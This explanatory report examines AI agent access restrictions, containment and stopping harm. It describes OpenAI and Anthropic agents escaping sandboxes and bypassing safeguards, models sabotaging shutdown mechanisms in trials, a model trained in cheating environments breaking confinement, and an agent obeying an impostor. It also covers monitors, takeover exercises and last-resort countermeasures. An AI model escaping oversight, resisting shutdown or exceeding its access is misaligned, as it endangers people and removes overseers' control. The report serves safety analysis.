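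In one of the scenarios reviewed, an AI gains wide access by performing well. It prevents cyberattacks so effectively that government, banks, hospitals and transport companies all adopt it. When it later begins to treat human delays as a security risk, it already has the access it needs to lock out administrators. The scenario is invented, but a growing share of agent tools can act as well as read, which suggests that users want agents with more access.

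Competition adds to the pressure to relax restrictions. If one accounting firm lets an agent file tax returns without review, it can charge less than a firm that checks each one. If serious errors are rare, the firm may win customers for years before one occurs. Some of the harm from a failure may also fall on other people, such as the teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents edited, so the company that grants access has less reason to be careful. Armed forces face even stronger pressure, because the side that waits for human approval may lose a battle.

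Frequent requests for approval also make people less careful. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. On average, a harmful request will arrive once every ten days, after about 2,000 that the user could have safely approved without reading. As users of Anthropic's coding agent gain experience, they turn approvals off more often, although they also interrupt the agent more.

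Asking for approval less often might make each request more effective. Only about 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls appeared irreversible, so an agent that makes 200 requests a day would make fewer than two if it asked only before those actions. The software that carries out the action should determine when approval is needed, because an agent that misjudges what a deletion will affect may also misjudge whether anyone can undo it.

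Stix and colleagues base their prediction that access will widen on an argument about incentives, not on measurements. Companies do sometimes restrict access, but Amazon began requiring a second person's review only after its coding tool deleted a working environment, and Railway delayed permanent deletions only after the loss at PocketOS.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies also cut their own models' access after the break-ins of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face incident the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

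For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. As of 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. Under its new rules, an agent running a high-risk job should no longer be able to reach the internet with a single break-in. OpenAI admits the changes caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

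In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI reported no easy way for agents to get out while hiding from its monitors.

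OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It tightened the limits on what the models could reach by barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August, both kinds of tests and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused.

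Anthropic found that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When an outside tester left internet access open by mistake, no second barrier stopped the models. Anthropic now asks testers to block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model, and check these restrictions before every test. In its own computing clusters, it blocks outgoing traffic by default and has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems.

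In October, a wider review found more cases, including the false police tip and one in which Mythos Preview used a flaw to run commands on a university's server. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Because of the restriction, Anthropic dropped some public tests or moved them offline, and an offline copy of the web is a less realistic test of an agent that will work on the live web.

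Both companies acted voluntarily and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Outsiders have had only a partial view. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

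### Restricting access or improving behaviour

Supporters of restriction argue that it is more dependable than training a model to behave well. In the office example, the manager can test the calendar token by trying to open an email with it. If the server refuses the request, it will keep refusing whatever the model writes, and no test gives the same assurance about how a model tends to behave.

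Anthropic has shown how much training can affect those propensities. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its confinement and attacked other systems. None of the Anthropic models tested for comparison misbehaved to the same degree. Better training can therefore make a model safer, but a developer may not know when its training has gone wrong. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

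Restrictions also failed repeatedly in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from environments that its engineers had built to contain them, and escaped again when the company asked them to try. But confining those agents was much harder than restricting the calendar agent. The calendar server accepts only a few kinds of request, while a research environment has to run almost any code a model writes, on software that may contain unknown flaws. The better a model is at finding flaws, the less its developer can rely on such an environment.

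Restricting an agent's access can make it less useful, which is the usual objection to doing so. A coding agent that cannot run code cannot test its work, and an agent that cannot browse the web cannot look up today's prices. This justifies granting the access a task requires, but no more. The calendar agent could still do its job after the manager took away its access to email and files. The conflict between safety and usefulness is hardest to avoid when nobody can list the necessary access in advance, as when a company asks an agent to fix whatever is wrong with its servers. The company then has to divide the work into narrower jobs or rely more on the model to behave well.

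Most developers will need both a model that rarely attempts harm and restrictions that stop most of its attempts. If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and restrictions stop 99% of its attempts, harm occurs in one task out of 100,000. This assumes that the attempts are unrelated to the gaps in the restrictions. A model that looks for a gap first, and acts only when it finds one, will succeed far more often. Restrictions therefore work better against mistakes than against a capable system that is trying to get around them.

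## Stopping and repairing harm that has begun

Restrictions on an AI's access sometimes fail, as they did repeatedly in 2026. The harm that follows depends on whether anyone notices, who can stop the system, how far the effects have spread by then, and how much people can repair.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies should prepare for such failures instead of relying only on developers to control what models can do. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations train capable models, one of them is more likely to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

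Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability once people have access to it, and they divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret designs, then sell the designs to a foreign government.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's contact details private, and the police can make punishment more likely.
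- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage after the theft. The manufacturer might keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't tell which designs work.

Screening DNA orders and checking bank customers' identities are forms of avoidance. Defence and remedy apply to cases that get past these checks.

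### Noticing an intrusion

An organisation can't stop harm it doesn't know about. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory about AI agents that had entered Indian organisations' live systems without authorization while developers were researching and testing the agents. Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that none of the affected organisations had noticed. They found out because the developers voluntarily reported the incidents.

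The advisory can't show how often organisations miss such intrusions, because it covers cases that developers reported. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruders on its own. But the Indian organisations depended on warnings from developers who kept records, searched them and were willing to admit what they found, and a criminal running a downloaded model will not send such a warning.

Some organisations that had been told about an attack were attacked again within days because they had not fully fixed the weaknesses. CERT-In advised organisations to remove exposed credentials, strengthen their login checks and keep security logs for at least 180 days. OpenAI told Australian agencies in September about access that took place in June, so an agency that kept its logs for only 30 days would have had no logs from June to check the report against.

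An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor that looked at the sequence of steps caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The payment agent from the earlier example acts every three minutes, so its owner would have about 11 minutes' warning. With an agent that takes one step a second, the owner would have less than four seconds, enough time for a program to intervene but not a person.

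### Who can order a stop

Several parties can each stop part of an agent's activity, but often none of them can stop all of it.

| Who acts | What they can cut off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Access to the model | Copies on computers the developer does not run |
| The company using the agent | The agent's accounts and the program that runs it | Tasks the agent has already sent to other services |
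| A cloud company | The computers it rents out | Copies running elsewhere |
| The owner of a system under attack | The agent's way in | Attacks on everyone else |

Governments can sometimes force a developer to act. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter against the bypass method.

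The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. It would have done little against a model that people had already downloaded. The government issued it under export-control powers, which lawmakers did not design for this purpose, and published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities.

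*The Law of Stop* examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but it does not specify who may order the interruption or what evidence they need.

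The same study analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no sign that anyone had stopped the harm in about 80% of them. Where someone could in principle have stopped an informational, economic or social harm, such as a fraud or a fake video, the usual obstacle was that nobody had clear authority to act. For physical harms and agents, the obstacle was more often that nobody had the technical means to stop them. These findings are rough, because two language models classified the incidents and a short news report may not mention that somebody switched the system off.

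### Why seconds matter

An agent can sell a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, so a stop order that needed even one phone call would have come too late. When harm is slower, delay increases the loss. If three managers must approve a stop and each takes five minutes to reply, the 1,000 payment agents make 5,000 more payments in the meantime, about 50 of them wrong.

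Stopping harm through official procedures can take a long time. An American workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. When harm takes only seconds, people have to set the conditions for a stop in advance and let a machine apply them, as stock exchanges do with trading halts.

An emergency button that anyone may press is also useless if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the emergency button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, though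 one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

Making a system easier to stop also makes it easier to stop by mistake. A sudden halt can throw people down an escalator, and in a chemical plant it can release heat and pressure that the running process kept under control. Operators of such plants therefore train to shut them down in a fixed order. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving hospital records could leave them split between the old system and the new one, so its owner needs a plan for stopping it safely at any point.

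An agent may also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Other agents resist being stopped. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The researchers designed these trials to provoke a conflict between finishing and stopping. In a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16%. Neither figure measures how often deployed agents resist, but both are high enough that an owner should not rely on the agent's cooperation. The owner can cancel the agent's passwords or disconnect it from the network. These measures work regardless of what text the model produces, as long as the agent can't change those controls.

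### Containing what an agent leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not cancel what it has already set in motion. The payment agent may have scheduled transfers for the next morning and promised suppliers money by email. An agent that has broken into a system may also have created accounts or left keys behind, as OpenAI's agents did.

The owner has to find everything the agent could reach and check each item. If the agent controlled a computer that held 500 passwords, the owner should change all 500, because the logs may not show which ones the agent copied. Staff also have to preserve the evidence before erasing the computer, because it may hold the only record of where else the agent went.

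Containment can itself cause harm. Disconnecting a hospital's network may stop an intruder from reaching the patient records, but it also stops doctors from reading them. The hospital can reduce this harm by dividing its network beforehand, so that staff can isolate the billing computers without disconnecting the wards.

### RAND's exercise on a global attack

When harm spreads across a whole country, these decisions involve many owners and possibly other governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 people in total: seven current or former senior government officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations.

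Each two-hour session had two parts. In the first, an unknown attacker had interfered with vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports described similar attacks around the world. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

Participants disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about who was to blame.

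| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess about who was attacking could start a war with a country whose help it needed, so participants in all four sessions wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which might help if each side believed what the other told it.

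Containment depends less on identifying the attacker. Hugging Face removed its intruders without knowing who had sent them. RAND's participants also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They doubted that the government could carry out such a shutdown. It would need to know which machines were in use and where, and to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others worried about security and civil rights, because a switch that lets officials disable every car of one model would be valuable to an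 attacker and a government could misuse it.

The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would find missing than of what would work. Nobody tested their proposals, and RAND wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread across the world's computer systems.

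### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses what the United States could do if an AI that threatened humanity had spread that far. It considers only measures that might work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a pulse strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

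Even that might not destroy the computers. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which the AI would need, but hospitals and the people fighting the AI would need it too. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

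Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies, but engineers built the internet to keep working when parts fail. The companies that carry most long-distance traffic could stop directing it, but many of them are outside the United States. Another option is to shut down the root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the information expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

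Cutting the physical connections would be slower still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the busiest would disrupt a lot of traffic, but private networks and satellites would still carry some of it. An internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each computer without using the internet themselves.

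The specialised AI tools do not yet exist. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Such a tool would have to be powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI but remain under human control, and the limits needed to control it might make it lose. Its main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

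Vermeer concludes that none of the three is reliable, even in combination, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore especially important. Smaller incidents may be easier to stop. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better when people know where the AI is running. He also assumed an AI that could survive without people to maintain its computers, which no existing system can do. If governments agreed on plans beforehand, they could coordinate many local shutdowns instead of attempting one drastic global measure.

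### Backups, manual operation and spare capacity

Stopping an AI agent may still leave people without something they need. *The Law of Stop* describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent does not immediately restore the water, because the plants take days to return to full capacity. A country can also lose such a supply without AI, as when a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

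Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should plan for a steady stream of AI accidents. He applies Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and notes that companies are adding agents to many such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

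Jackson's main point is that the economic benefit a country gets from AI is what remains after it pays for accidents, so a country that recovers well may overtake one that adopted AI earlier. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents. Another starts a year later and gains only $80 billion a year, but loses $10 billion. The second country's total net gain equals the first's seven years after the first one started, and is larger from then on.

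The argument gives governments a selfish reason to invest in recovery. It is weaker for a single company, which may keep the gains from an agent while its customers or strangers bear some of the losses. Jackson also relies on hypothetical futures, since nobody yet knows how much AI accidents will cost.

Backups are the cheapest way to prepare for data loss. Copying a database every hour instead of every night reduces the most work a company can lose from a day's to an hour's. The agent must not be able to delete the copies, so they need separate passwords or should be kept on a disk that is usually offline. Staff should also practise restoring them, since an untested copy may not work or may take a week to load.

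Backups are less useful against slow damage. If an agent alters one customer record in 1,000 and nobody notices for three months, a company that keeps copies for 30 days has no clean copy left. It would need older copies or a separate record of every change.

People need a way to run physical services without computers, as Ukrainian crews did when they closed circuit breakers by hand. Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations, and each fills a tank that holds 12 hours of water. The AI that runs the pumps fails, and a crew needs an hour to restart each station by hand. Six crews finish in ten hours, before any tank is empty. If the company has cut its staff to two crews because the AI usually does the work, they restart only 24 stations in 12 hours, and the other 36 tanks run dry.

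Spare capacity can make up for a shortage of staff. If each tank held 36 hours of water, two crews would have enough time to restart every station. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals for the same reason, along with practice in restarting the power grid. Spare capacity costs money every day and seems wasteful until something fails, so a company under pressure to cut costs may give it up. Spare equipment must also not share the fault that stopped the original, and a second set of pumps controlled by the same AI would probably stop with the first.

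Some harm can't be repaired. No government can bring back the dead or make people forget a hospital's leaked records. Other harm can be remedied, at least in part. Compensation can spread the cost of an attack, and countries can rerun elections, as Bernardi and colleagues point out that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done.

### Whether defences can keep pace

People who want to protect infrastructure against more capable AI disagree about whether it can be done. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent system would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, a 256-bit key used in modern encryption has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵⁰ years to try them all, and greater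 intelligence would not help unless the encryption had a flaw.

The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* responds that attackers can get around such limits by persuading someone to hand over the key. People have already defeated many of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend. Stuxnet, for instance, reached equipment not connected to the internet. The essay also argues that repeatedly checking and upgrading security could take years, which would be too slow if AI improved quickly. It adds that a superintelligent system might invent weapons nobody had prepared for.

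Both sides see promise in requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI has a 5% chance of persuading any one person, and three people must agree independently, its chance of persuading all three is 1 in 8,000. If it tried 50 such groups, it would have about a 0.6% chance of persuading at least one. But their decisions may not be independent, because an argument or a forged order that convinces one person may convince the others. Organisations would also have to keep all three people, even though removing two would save money.

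Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders access to the most capable models first, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. Whether this works depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly system owners can use it. Six months would be plenty for a software company that releases updates every week, but a water company that stops its pumps for maintenance once a year might still be exposed when the six months ended. The fixes also have to reach everyone, and attackers may start within days of a warning, as in the PaperCut campaign.

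The sceptics are therefore most convincing about software, where defenders have to keep finding flaws as models improve. A relief valve with no electronics and a disk in a locked cupboard do not need updating whenever a better model appears. But such protections take time to install, and they would not stop an AI from stealing data or deceiving people. The essay still supports trying to build defences, because one that worked would protect people against any dangerous AI, whoever built it. It expresses regret that researchers and policymakers, such as those at RAND, are not yet saying that a superintelligent AI might take over and that they will harden the world to prevent it.
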